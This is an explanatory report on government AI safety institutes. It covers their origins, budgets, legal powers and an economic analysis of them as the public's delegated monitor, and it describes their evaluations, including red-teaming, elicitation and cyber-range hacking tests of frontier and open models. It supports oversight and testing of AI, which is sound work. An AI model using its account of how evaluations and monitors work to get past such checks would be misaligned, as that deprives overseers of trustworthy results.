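# Government AI safety institutes as the public's monitor of AI developers

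## What are government AI safety institutes, and what may they do?

Government AI safety institutes are state bodies that test advanced AI models for dangers to the public and report their findings to their governments. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and other countries, including Japan, Canada and Australia, have since set up their own. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) are the two oldest and still matter most, because they deal directly with the few companies that build the strongest models. People in the field call all such bodies institutes, whatever their official names.

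Private citizens have no practical way to check what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google reports about the safety of a new model. A government AI safety institute can sometimes check these claims before the model goes on sale. The institutes can therefore be seen as the public's monitor, making checks that millions of people could not or would not make themselves. Whether they deserve that description depends a good deal on their legal form, funding and powers. Most are research units inside a ministry and cannot stop a company from releasing a model.

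### What the institutes test, and how

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. The definition is relative, so a model drops out of the class once better ones appear. The AI Security Institute has measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, in hacking skill. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. An institute's results therefore go out of date quickly. An institute can download an open model once it is released, but it needs the developer's cooperation to see any model before release.

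An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, and a pre-deployment evaluation takes place before the developer releases the model. To test hacking skill, for instance, evaluators might build a small computer network with known weaknesses, give the model the tools a human attacker would have, and record how far it gets over many attempts.

In 2026 the institutes' international network completed its first joint guidance on how to run such tests. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) outlines the steps. Evaluators first define what they want to learn and pick benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) that suit it. Then, to make results comparable, they attend to the settings under which the model produces its answers and the criteria for scoring them. Next they repeatedly adjust prompts and tools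 until the model performs as well as it can, a process called elicitation. Throughout, they keep logs and look for bugs in the test itself.

Elicitation, the work of drawing out what a model can do, deserves the most attention from anyone reading an institute's results. When a model fails a task, it may lack the ability or the evaluators may have prompted it badly, and the score alone doesn't show which. A low score is reassuring only if the evaluators tried hard to raise it. Singapore's institute takes up another problem in a companion piece to the guidance. Testing a model alone can misjudge how a system behaves in real use, because users usually interact with a model through a system that adds instructions, tools and filters.

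In red-teaming, testers pose as hostile users and try to make the model do what its developer trained it to refuse, such as explaining how to make a nerve agent. A trick that works is called a jailbreak. A capability evaluation measures what a model could do for someone, while this kind of red-teaming measures how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. An institute needs both measurements because a dangerous ability is much more urgent when the safeguards are weak.

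### How the institutes came about

The institutes date from the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched AISI there. It grew out of a taskforce from earlier that year and is now part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The same week, the Biden administration announced an American institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that works on measurement and technical standards. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the American institute and to follow the administration's guidelines for tests.

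Japan opened an institute in February 2024, and Singapore, South Korea and Canada followed later that year. The European Commission also set up its AI Office in 2024, but to carry out a law, the EU's AI Act. France followed in early 2025. Australia's government announced an institute only in November 2025. The institute gives advice, whereas the advisory body it replaced was expected to develop mandatory guardrails for AI, according to Dudley-Nicholson in *AI on a budget*.

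The names have changed several times:

- The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, the date of both the release from DSIT (2025) and ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025).
- The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It became CAISSI between 21 July 2026, when Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, still used the older name, and 12 October, the date of Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).
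- The International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science on 8 December 2025, going by MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025).

### The international network

The network dates from November 2024. The AI Security Institute (AISI) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Counts of institutes vary depending on what is included. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that ten countries besides Britain have set up bodies like AISI, but the network's list has only eight, because its ten members include Britain and the EU. Membership also does not prove that a country has a working institute, since Australia had been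 a member for about a year when it announced its own. China is not a member, although Chinese companies built both of the open models in AISI's comparison.

The network's members try to agree on how to test AI systems so that a result from one institute means the same to another. They meet alongside the big machine-learning conferences, in San Diego in December 2025 and in Seoul in 2026. The UK became coordinator when the network was renamed, as the British government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. It also helps that several other national institutes use Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations. But the members remain national bodies with national aims. NIST (2026) wrote that the American center would continue to advocate for both US interests and good measurement science in the network.

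Two of the papers that members published around the Seoul meeting are relevant to what the public can expect from an institute. The French institute considers what evaluators should do when they lack enough time, computing power, access and expertise, as they usually do. It advises them to identify first which decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision, then to begin with light tests and go deeper only where those show something. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about a test's aims and methods, but should withhold sensitive details of chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber test sets, and of successful jailbreaks. Publishing these details could help people misuse a model. It could also spoil the test, because the questions might end up in the training data of future models. These exceptions are sensible, but they leave outsiders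 unable to repeat an institute's most important tests, even if it publishes everything it safely can, so citizens must to some extent take its word.

### Money, staff and legal powers

The table compares six of these bodies. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Body | Parent | Budget and staff | Main tasks | Power over developers by statute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | DSIT | About £60m a year from 2026–27, plus £120m announced in October 2026; over 100 technical staff | Tests models before release, researches safeguards, briefs governments | No |
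| US CAISSI | Commerce Department, through NIST | US$10m a year | Tests models, develops evaluation standards | No |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | – | Supervises developers of general-purpose AI models | Yes, the AI Act |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry | – | Writes guidance on evaluation and safety | No |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | C$50m over five years | Researches risks and test methods | No |
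| Australian AI Safety Institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | A$29.9m over four years; still hiring in its first months | Monitors, tests, advises | No |

Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported in June 2025 that AISI would get £240 million of the £2 billion for the British government's AI action plan, and Highways Magazine reports that the £2 billion covers 2026–27 to 2029–30. Spread evenly, AISI's share is £60 million a year. That fits the Associated Press's estimate, on ABC News, that the American center's $10 million is about one-eighth of the British budget, and the A$120 million a year that Dudley-Nicholson gives for Britain in a report on an Australian Senate hearing. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI. If the new money covers the same four years, AISI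 will have about £90 million a year and the American center about a twelfth of that.

The United States is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but its institute's budget is of the same order as that of Canada's institute, which averages C$10 million (roughly US$7 million) a year. Australia's institute has a smaller budget, averaging about A$7.5 million a year, and only A$3.5 million of the total was for the financial year in which senators questioned the minister about it.

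Staff numbers are harder to compare, because institutes count different things. AISI's figure of more than 100 covers only technical staff, not the officials who work on policy and operations. The Associated Press gives no headcount for CAISI but calls it tiny. A few people can matter a lot in a body that small, and in October 2026 Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House.

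AISI is a directorate, a division of an ordinary government department, although its name and website give the impression of a separate organization. DSIT's accounting officer system statement (DSIT, 2026) lists the agencies and other public bodies around the department, from the Met Office to the Information Commissioner's Office, but not AISI. Each of the department's non-departmental public bodies has an independent board and an accounting officer who answers to Parliament for its money, and some bodies at arm's length from DSIT owe their independence to an Act of Parliament. Within the core department, by contrast, authority runs from the permanent secretary, its most senior official, down through directors general and directors, and ministers make the policy decisions. DSIT's annual report for 2025–26 (DSIT, 2026) names two parts of the department that are functionally independent of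 it, the Government Office for Science and the Regulatory Horizons Council, but AISI is not one of them. A minister can therefore rename AISI or change its aims without a new law from Parliament.

The Associated Press describes CAISI as an independent division of the Commerce Department. In practice, the head of its parent institute is also its acting director, and its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Australia chose the ministerial model deliberately. Tim Ayres, the minister responsible, told the Senate that the institute would stay inside the industry department, much as the British and Canadian institutes sit within their own countries' departments, and that it would advise and not regulate.

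Suppose testers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) discover, two weeks before a launch, that a new model gives real help with making a biological weapon. They can tell the developer and suggest fixes. They can also brief ministers and allied governments, which AISI counts among its regular tasks. In the longer run, AISI can work on better safeguards itself or fund others to do so, and it has put more than £15 million into research grants. But if the company decides to go ahead, AISI cannot delay the launch or fine the company, and it has no legal right to see the company's next model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI relies on developers' goodwill and that only legislation could change this. Developers have cooperated substantially so far, and DSIT reports that AISI has access agreements with the major frontier developers and has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models.

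AISI and CAISI test models that companies agree to hand over, but their governments have given them no power to set standards that developers must meet. The US car safety regulator does have that power over carmakers. As the Associated Press points out, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, shares the data with the public and then sets national standards that manufacturers have to meet. Of the six bodies in the table, only the EU AI Office has legal powers over the developers of frontier models.

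The British government has recently given AISI more to do without changing its powers. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement that would, among other things, let independent experts check how developers manage the risks of their models. AISI is to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting. For now, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham is offering developers AISI's expertise for independent evaluations of their models, and they may decline the offer.

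## Why would citizens need a delegated monitor, and is a state institute one?

A citizen who wanted to check an AI developer's safety claims would have to hire experts and pay for computing time. If the check led the developer to fix a dangerous model, everyone else would be safer too, including people who had paid nothing toward it. Economists call such a benefit a public good, which Mancur Olson defined in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) as a good that nobody can feasibly withhold from the rest of a group once one member has it.

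Some of what a tester produces does not fit that definition. A firm could sell its test results only to subscribers, as consumer magazines sell reviews of washing machines. But people buy reviews to decide what to buy. The dangers that institutes test for, such as help with hacking or with a biological weapon, fall largely on people who may never have used the model and would have little reason to subscribe. No one can sell protection from an epidemic to one house and deny it to the house next door.

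### When one person would pay for everyone

Olson asked when one member of a group would pay for a public good alone. The good costs C and is worth V to the group as a whole, and the member gets a fraction F of that value. Paying alone makes sense only if the member's share of the benefit, F × V, is greater than the whole cost, C.

AISI's budget of about £60 million a year can stand in for C. If Britain's roughly 28 million households share the benefit of its work equally, one household would pay for the work alone only if the total benefit exceeded £60 million times 28 million, or about £1.7 quadrillion a year, which is well over ten times the world's annual economic output. For the households together, the work is worth doing once the benefit passes £60 million, or a little over £2 each. If the benefit falls between those two figures, all the households would be better off with the monitoring,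 but none has a reason to provide it alone.

Cheaper checks have the same problem. If a qualified person needs two days to review one model's safety report, and those days are worth £500, the review would have to bring the British public £14 billion in benefits before the reviewer's own share exceeded the £500.

Shares of the benefit are rarely equal, as Olson emphasized. The table shows how large the yearly benefit of AISI's work would have to be for someone with a given share of it to pay the £60 million alone.

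| Share of the benefit | Total benefit needed |
|---|---|
| One household in 28 million | £1.7 quadrillion |
| 0.01 percent | £600 billion |
| 1 percent | £6 billion |
| 10 percent | £600 million |
| All of it | £60 million |

A large insurer might conceivably bear 1 percent of a country's losses from AI-assisted hacking. It would then have reason to pay for tests by itself if they prevented more than £6 billion of such losses a year. But it would ignore the dangers it does not insure, and it would stop testing too early. In Olson's model, a member keeps buying more of the good until its share of the extra benefit to the group equals the extra cost. With a share of 1 percent, the insurer stops when one more pound of testing brings the public £100, although the public would gain from any test worth more than it costs. Smaller companies that benefit from the insurer's tests would then have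 even less reason to pay for their own. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he meant no moral judgment by the word.

### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

Olson sorted groups by whether anyone in them passes this test. A privileged group has at least one member who gains enough from the good to provide it alone, so the group will probably get some of it without organizing. In an intermediate group, nobody gains that much, but the members are few enough to notice whether each one contributes. They may or may not strike a bargain. A latent group is so large that nobody notices whether any one member contributes. Its members will not contribute, however valuable the good is to them together, unless someone gives each of them a separate reason to. Olson called such reasons selective incentives, because they treat those who contribute differently from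 those who don't. Examples are a fine for not contributing and a benefit that only contributors receive.

British households are a latent group on this scheme, but they don't test AI models themselves mainly because the work costs far more than any one household has at stake, not because there are so many of them. A reading list for the University of Wisconsin's *Soc 626 Interests and the Problem of Collective Action* describes Olson's argument as misleading and links to a proof by the sociologist Pamela Oliver that his equations do not depend on group size. The household example supports her. The £1.7 quadrillion figure only restates that one household would have to value AISI's work at £60 million a year. If Britain had just a thousand households, each with the same stake in safer AI as now, none of them would pay £60 million either. Group size does matter when people must divide a fixed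 benefit, and it raises the cost of organizing, which Olson counted separately. But a much cheaper way of checking models would do more for private monitoring than a smaller public would.

People also contribute more than Olson's theory implies. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom notes that his claim became known as the "zero contribution thesis". Taken literally, it is wrong, since academics, journalists and charities examine AI models without any government paying them to. Olson himself thought his theory was not particularly useful for explaining charities and religious bodies. It seems right to use a weaker version, that volunteers will do some checking but much less than the public would benefit from.

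### Why worried people still do not check

More public alarm about AI would not change this. Olson made a similar argument about an industry whose members would all gain from a lobbying campaign. Even if every one of them were completely convinced of the campaign's value, he argued, self-interested members of a large industry would still leave the paying to others. Worry raises the value that a household puts on monitoring, perhaps from £2 a year to £200 or £2,000, but not to £60 million.

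Small shareholders are in much the same position toward the companies they own. Zeckhauser and Pound, in *Are Large Shareholders Effective Monitors?*, distinguish two obstacles they face. Finding out what the managers are doing may take a shareholder more time and money than the knowledge is worth, and even a well-informed shareholder has too few votes to change anything. The result is usually called rational apathy. People do not monitor because their own share of the benefit doesn't justify the effort and expense, though they may be very frightened. Citizens face both obstacles with AI companies, and the lack of influence may be the worse of the two. A citizen who proved that a new model was dangerous would still have to persuade its developer to act.

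Worried people can vote, sign a petition or write to their representative in minutes, and if enough of them do, a government may decide to pay for a monitor. Public worry can therefore create and sustain an institute even if no citizen reads a test report. However, citizens will have as little reason to read the institute's reports as the company's, so it is hard for them to know whether the institute is doing its job.

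### Is an institute a privileged actor?

A state institute does work that no household would do because the government pays for it with taxes that citizens have to pay. This differs from the privileged actor in Olson's scheme, a member that gains enough from a good to supply it alone. If AISI's tests are worth £600 million a year to the British public, AISI keeps none of that, and its staff are safer only in the way that everyone else is.

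This is Olson's other remedy, coercion. He pointed out that no major state in modern history has supported itself with voluntary contributions, despite patriotism, national ideologies and the obvious usefulness of law and order. He called a latent group "mobilized" when coercion or individual rewards lead it to act. In his terms, British taxpayers are a mobilized latent group, and AISI is an agent they pay.

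A privileged actor needs no supervision, because it pays for the work and suffers if the work is bad. A paid agent does need it, because it draws the same salary whether its tests are thorough or perfunctory. But taxation can in principle fund more testing. A privileged actor stops once further testing isn't worth the money to it, whereas a government can continue until another pound spent on testing brings the public only a pound of benefit. Nothing guarantees that ministers will choose that amount, or come near it.

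Ministers themselves might be the privileged actors. In a passage that Olson quotes, David Hume observed that two neighbors can agree to drain a meadow they share, but a thousand people cannot. Hume thought that government solves this problem because rulers have an immediate interest in the good of their subjects. An elected minister has some interest of this kind, since a disaster that the government's testers missed could end the minister's career. But that interest is in avoiding blame, mostly before the next election. Olson trusted governments less than Hume did. He remarked that states often have ambitions apart from those of their citizens, and he cited the sociologist Max Weber on organizations that outlive their purpose because some official makes a living from them.

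### Large and small states

The label of privileged actor fits better among states, because a single state can receive a sizable share of a benefit that many states enjoy. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) works out the consequences for military alliances, using two imaginary allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, which can buy defense at the same price. Alone, each would buy defense until another unit was worth no more to it than the price. Big Atlantis values defense more highly, so it would buy more.

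Once they are allies, each gets the other's defense free. When Big Atlantis has bought the amount it wants, Little Atlantis already has more than it would have bought for itself, so it buys nothing. More realistically, Little Atlantis spends some of the money it saves on defense, which makes the division of the burden less extreme but still lopsided. The allies also end up with too little defense in total, because each counts only the benefit to itself. The same would apply to AI tests. If one more test costs £1 million and ten countries each value it at £300,000, no country will buy it on its own, even though it is worth £3 million to the ten together.

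Olson and Zeckhauser checked this against NATO's figures for 1964. Across 14 members, the rank correlation between the size of the economy and the share of it that went to defense was 0.49, where 1 would mean the rankings matched exactly. The United States spent 9.0 percent and Luxembourg 1.7 percent. The correlation is moderate, with some large exceptions such as Portugal, which had the second-smallest economy and spent 7.7 percent. Portugal was then fighting an independence movement in Angola, and Olson and Zeckhauser used that war as an example of spending that serves a purely national aim while adding to an alliance's strength.

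Their comparison with NATO's shared pipelines and depots is more persuasive. Members had agreed in advance what percentage of any new spending each would pay, so no country could leave the next pipeline to its allies. The pattern reversed, and smaller economies tended to pay a larger fraction of their income, with a rank correlation of minus 0.54. The same countries behaved differently under a different rule, as one would expect if they were responding to incentives and the small ones weren't simply less responsible. The comparison isn't a clean experiment, because the pipelines and depots stood in continental Europe and eventually became the property of the host countries, which gave many of the smaller members other reasons to pay.

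The countries with AI institutes resemble an alliance in that, if AISI persuades a developer to fix a model before release, people are safer in every country where the model is on sale. The American center's budget is far smaller than AISI's, although a simple reading of Olson and Zeckhauser's theory of alliances implies that the United States, as the largest economy in the institutes' network, should pay the most. But by a large ally they meant one that places a high absolute value on the common good, and they expected a more worried country to pay more than its share even if it was no richer than its partners. This makes the theory hard to refute, since one can explain any budget afterward by supposing that the country cared more. Still, it is sensible to describe Britain as a privileged actor among states if its government judges that AISI's benefits to Britain alone exceed its cost, counting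 early knowledge of new models and whatever prestige comes with it. Countries with small institutes can then rely on British work and have little reason to duplicate it.

### Diamond's model of a delegated monitor

Olson's theory explains why someone has to pay a monitor, but not whether the monitor will then do the work. The standard treatment of that question comes from banking. *Financial Intermediation and Delegated Monitoring* (Diamond, 1984) based a theory of banks on the cost of monitoring borrowers and of giving the monitor a reason to be diligent. A bank can check a borrower once on behalf of thousands of savers, but this helps only if the savers do not then have to check the bank. *Financial Intermediation as Delegated Monitoring* (Diamond, 1996) restated the argument with simple numbers.

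The model has four quantities:

- K is the cost of monitoring a borrower once.
- m is the number of lenders, the people on whose behalf the monitoring takes place.
- S is what monitoring saves, or in other words the loss if nobody monitors.
- D is the delegation cost, the cost of keeping the delegated monitor diligent and honest.

Delegation is worthwhile when K + D, the cost of using a delegate, is no greater than the smaller of S and m × K. S is the loss from doing without monitoring, and m × K is the cost of having every lender monitor separately.

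In Diamond's example, a firm needs $1 million and raises it from 10,000 savers with $100 each. Its project has an 80 percent chance of bringing in $1.4 million and will otherwise bring in $1 million, but only the firm's owner will see the result. Checking it costs each saver $200. If all 10,000 checked, they would spend $2 million, twice the size of the loan.

Suppose first that nobody checks. A contract that gives the savers a share of the profits is useless, because the owner will report the lowest profit possible and keep the rest. A debt contract works better. The owner promises a fixed sum, and if he pays less, the savers shut the firm down, which in this example destroys everything it has. To earn 5 percent on average, the savers have to demand $1,312,500, because they will receive it only 80 percent of the time. The owner pays in a good year because he then keeps what is left. There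 is a 20 percent chance of a bad year, when he can't pay and the savers destroy $1 million of value because they can't tell bad luck from cheating. The expected loss, S, is therefore $200,000.

A lender who had spent the $200 on checking could accept $1 million in a bad year and let the firm keep operating. A banker could check on behalf of all the savers at once. But the savers cannot see whether the banker checks, or what he finds, so they seem to have the same problem with him as they had with the firm. Diamond's solution is to put the banker under a debt contract too. The banker promises the depositors a fixed sum, loses the bank if he fails to pay it, and keeps whatever remains if he succeeds.

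With a single borrower this achieves nothing, because the bank fails whenever the borrower has a bad year. With two borrowers whose results are independent, the chance that both have a bad year is 4 percent, and the income from a good loan can cover the shortfall on a bad one. The bank can then charge its borrowers 18.875 percent, compared with the 31.25 percent that savers would have to demand if they lent without monitoring. At that rate the banker gains just enough from checking to make it worthwhile.

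Delegation still has a cost. The banker's customers have to leave him an expected profit of $60,800 per loan, beyond the cost of checking, so that he has a reason to check. The bank also has a 4 percent chance of failing and wasting $2 million, an expected cost of $40,000 per loan. D is therefore $100,800, and K + D is $101,000, about half of the $200,000 that the savers would lose without monitoring. Diamond prints a higher D of $140,800 because he adds the failure cost of both loans to the banker's profit on one. On either figure, delegation is cheaper than having no monitoring. As the bank adds more independent loans, good and bad luck average out, and both the risk of failure and the profit the banker needs shrink toward zero.

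### Why the banker checks, and why an institute might not

Depositors in this model can judge the banker by whether they are paid, without understanding lending. Diversification makes this a fair test, because a bank that checks its borrowers and holds many independent loans will nearly always be able to pay.

AISI owes the public no fixed sum on a set date, and no event counts as a default. If a model goes on sale and no disaster follows, the tests may have been good, or the model may have been harmless anyway. Suppose that careless testing carries a 1 percent chance of disaster each year. An institute that did no useful work would still have about a 90 percent chance of seeing no disaster in ten years.

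Diversification does not help much either. A handful of companies build most of the leading models, with similar methods, and AISI uses much the same tools and staff for each test. If its testers fail to draw out a dangerous skill in one model, they may well miss it in the next. Diamond acknowledged a similar weakness in real banks, whose borrowers tend to get into financial trouble at the same time. Unlike a bank, which eventually learns which loans were not repaid, an institute may never learn which of its reassuring results were wrong.

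*Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), by Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz, gives a more general answer to the problem of the idle monitor. When two men lift heavy cargo into a truck together, nobody can tell from the loaded truck how hard each of them worked, so each is tempted to slack. They can appoint someone to watch them, but the watcher may slack too. Alchian and Demsetz proposed that the watcher should keep the residual, which is what the team earns after everyone else has received an agreed payment. Any slacking the watcher overlooks then reduces the watcher's own income. Diamond's banker also keeps the residual, which in his case is what is left after he pays the depositors.

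An institute has no obvious residual. In theory, a government could pay AISI 1 percent of the harm it prevents, or £6 million a year if it prevented £600 million of harm. But nobody can measure harm that did not happen, and AISI, which knows most about it, would have an incentive to overestimate it. Paying for each flaw found would be easier, but it would encourage testers to look for many small flaws that are easy to prove. They would also earn nothing for establishing that a model is safe, which is often what the public needs to know.

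In a company with many small owners, it may not be worthwhile for any of them to watch the managers. Shleifer and Vishny (1986), in *Large Shareholders and Corporate Control*, modeled how one large minority owner eases this problem. Suppose a fund owns 10 percent of a company worth £1 billion. If it spends £5 million investigating the managers and this raises the company's value by £100 million, the fund gains £10 million, and the other owners gain £90 million without spending anything. Someone with £1,000 of shares would gain £100 from the same investigation and would never pay for it. The solution is only partial because the fund will not act unless it expects to raise the company's value by more than £50 million, even though the owners as a whole would profit from any increase above £5 million.

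Such a fund is a privileged actor in Olson's sense. In *Blockholders*, a review of research on large shareholders, Edmans and Holderness (2018) start from property rights and consider these owners critical to overcoming free-riding. AISI, by contrast, has no property right in the public's safety. Large investors in AI companies own a claim on profits and often have good access to the managers, but they have a financial reason to prevent harm to outsiders only as far as the harm would cost the company money.

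Strict monitoring can also do damage, so more of it is not automatically better. Burkart, Gromb and Panunzi (1997), in *Large shareholders, monitoring, and the value of the firm*, argued that managers who expect a powerful owner to overrule them show less initiative, even if each intervention would be justified at the time. Similarly, an AI developer that expects a state tester to use any findings against it may look less hard for problems in its own models, or write less down. This is only an analogy, and the remedy is not a lax monitor.

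Institute staff may still do careful work. Many people on a fixed salary do, out of professional pride, concern for their reputation, or belief in the purpose of the job, and some of AISI's researchers could presumably earn more elsewhere. The economic models leave out these motives, which may be strong. But citizens cannot observe them and have no contract that preserves them when the staff or the minister changes.

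### Does delegation pay anyway?

Diamond's inequality gives a rough way to judge whether a state institute is worth having despite its weak incentives. For AISI, the cost of monitoring, K, is £60 million a year, and the number of households, m, is 28 million. It would cost £1.7 quadrillion for every household to fund its own institute, so the only realistic alternative to a shared monitor is no public monitoring. Delegation is therefore worthwhile if £60 million plus D, the cost of delegation, is less than S, the benefit of monitoring. If the tests prevented £600 million of expected harm a year, D could be as high as £540 million, nine times AISI's budget. A shared monitor can therefore be worth having even when its diligence is in considerable doubt, and there is room to spend generously on auditors and outside reviewers.

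But everything depends on S, which includes only the harm that monitoring prevents and so is much smaller than the total harm that AI might do. If dangerous flaws in new models would cause £10 billion of expected harm a year, AISI finds flaws that account for half of that harm, and developers fix a fifth of what it finds, then S is £1 billion. A less diligent institute would find fewer flaws, which would lower S. If developers fixed nothing, the tests would prevent harm only if governments acted on the warnings, for instance by preparing hospitals or strengthening their own computer systems.

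An institute differs from Diamond's bank in its incentives, but it differs even more in its power to act on what it finds. The bank's monitoring is valuable because the bank can shut the firm down, and so can make the owner pay what the firm is able to pay. AISI is a delegated monitor in that it gathers information for people who would otherwise duplicate the work or skip it. But it has no power to stop a launch, so most of the value of its tests depends on what developers choose to do with the results.

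## What have the institutes found, and did it change what developers did?

In April 2026 AISI published its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed one of the largest jumps in hacking skill AISI had measured.

### One evaluation from start to finish

The AI Security Institute (AISI) wanted to know whether an attacker with a foothold in a company's network could leave the rest of the break-in to a model. Its older tests were capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model exploits a software weakness to find hidden text. Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of the expert-level puzzles, and no model could solve any of these before April 2025. But the puzzles could not show whether a model could complete a break-in, because each tests only one skill, as AISI noted, and a real attack can take dozens of steps on many machines.

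Experts therefore built The Last Ones, a cyber range, which is a simulated network for practicing attacks. It has about 20 machines in four subnetworks, with deliberate weaknesses. An attacker has to complete 32 steps to get from a first look around to control of the whole network.

For tests like this, AISI usually switches off the filters that block hacking requests in the public version of a model, so that it measures the model's skill and not the quality of the filters. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version, which Anthropic also gave to its partners, completed it in 6 of 10, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. With only ten attempts each, luck could explain the difference, but testers can't assume that an early version is as capable as the final one. Independent evaluators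 used to get about five weeks with a model before its launch and now sometimes get five days, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

In each attempt, the model works alone. It types commands, reads the output and tries again until it finishes or has used 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. AISI then counts the steps the model completed. The table compares Mythos Preview with models that AISI tested later on the same range, some jointly with the US center.

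| Model | Average steps completed, of 32 | Complete attacks in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 17 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 |
| Most capable US models by July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 to 7 |

AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the whole attack. This estimate gives only a rough idea of how a model compares with a person. The comparison is more reliable in biology, where AISI has scored people with doctorates on the same questions as the models.

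AISI then recommends ways for the developer to reduce the risk, while the public gets a blog post with the scores and their limits. The main limit is that the cyber range has no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. A model that completes it could probably take over a small, badly protected network, but the result is weak evidence that it could take over a well-guarded one.

### How far behind are the open models?

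The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model. These measures don't work for open models, which anyone can download, so AISI measured how long open models take to catch up with closed ones in hacking.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, then matched each open-weight model to a closed one with about the same score and counted the months between their release dates. Eighteen tasks suited people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suited apprentices, 19 suited practitioners with three to ten years' experience, and 8 required more than ten years. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched two closed models from February,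 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one that was five months older. On a separate test, The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model from November 2025.

The shorter figure deserves more weight. AISI has only a few ranges, and a model that stalls on one may lack hacking skill or may be bad at following a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the real gap is probably a little smaller than it measured. A full run on the range cost much less with DeepSeek V4-Pro ($1.19) than with the closed models used for comparison (about $85). The DeepSeek model got less far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the same money.

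A hospital's security staff could use the gap to estimate how long they have to prepare. If a closed model can take over a weakly defended network in April, the average gap suggests that an open model will be able to do so between August and November. AISI warned that its figures don't predict whether open models will match the jump made by Mythos Preview. In July, Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed the range once in ten attempts, which made it much less reliable than Mythos Preview.

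Closed models were also improving faster than AISI had expected. AISI tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports. At that rate the length grows to almost 6 times its starting value in a year, compared with 2.8 times at the earlier rate. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

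### Chinese models and their developers' claims

According to NIST, the American center publishes evaluations of Chinese models under instructions in President Trump's AI Action Plan. In November 2025 it found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but behind the leading American ones. These instructions give the center some motive to rate Chinese models poorly, so its method matters more than usual.

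The center's April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published under the name CAISI, had several protections against bias. Staff used nine benchmarks in five fields, from hacking to mathematics, and committed to them before seeing the results. Two of the nine used questions that were not public, so the model was unlikely to have been trained on them. Staff also repeated one of DeepSeek's own tests and got the same result, which makes it less likely that they had set the model up badly.

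To combine the scores, the center borrowed a method from school exams, item response theory. It gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and it assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of solving it. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On the center's published scale, where an extra 200 points roughly triples the odds of success, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

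DeepSeek's technical report made V4 Pro look much closer to the frontier than the center's tests did. The report put it level with American models that were two months old, while the center found it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent on one public mathematics benchmark, but on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

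AISI estimated that the same model was five months behind on short hacking tasks. The center's estimate was eight months, but the two institutes tested different skills and calculated the gap differently. The estimates therefore don't contradict each other, and neither measures how far behind Chinese AI is in general.

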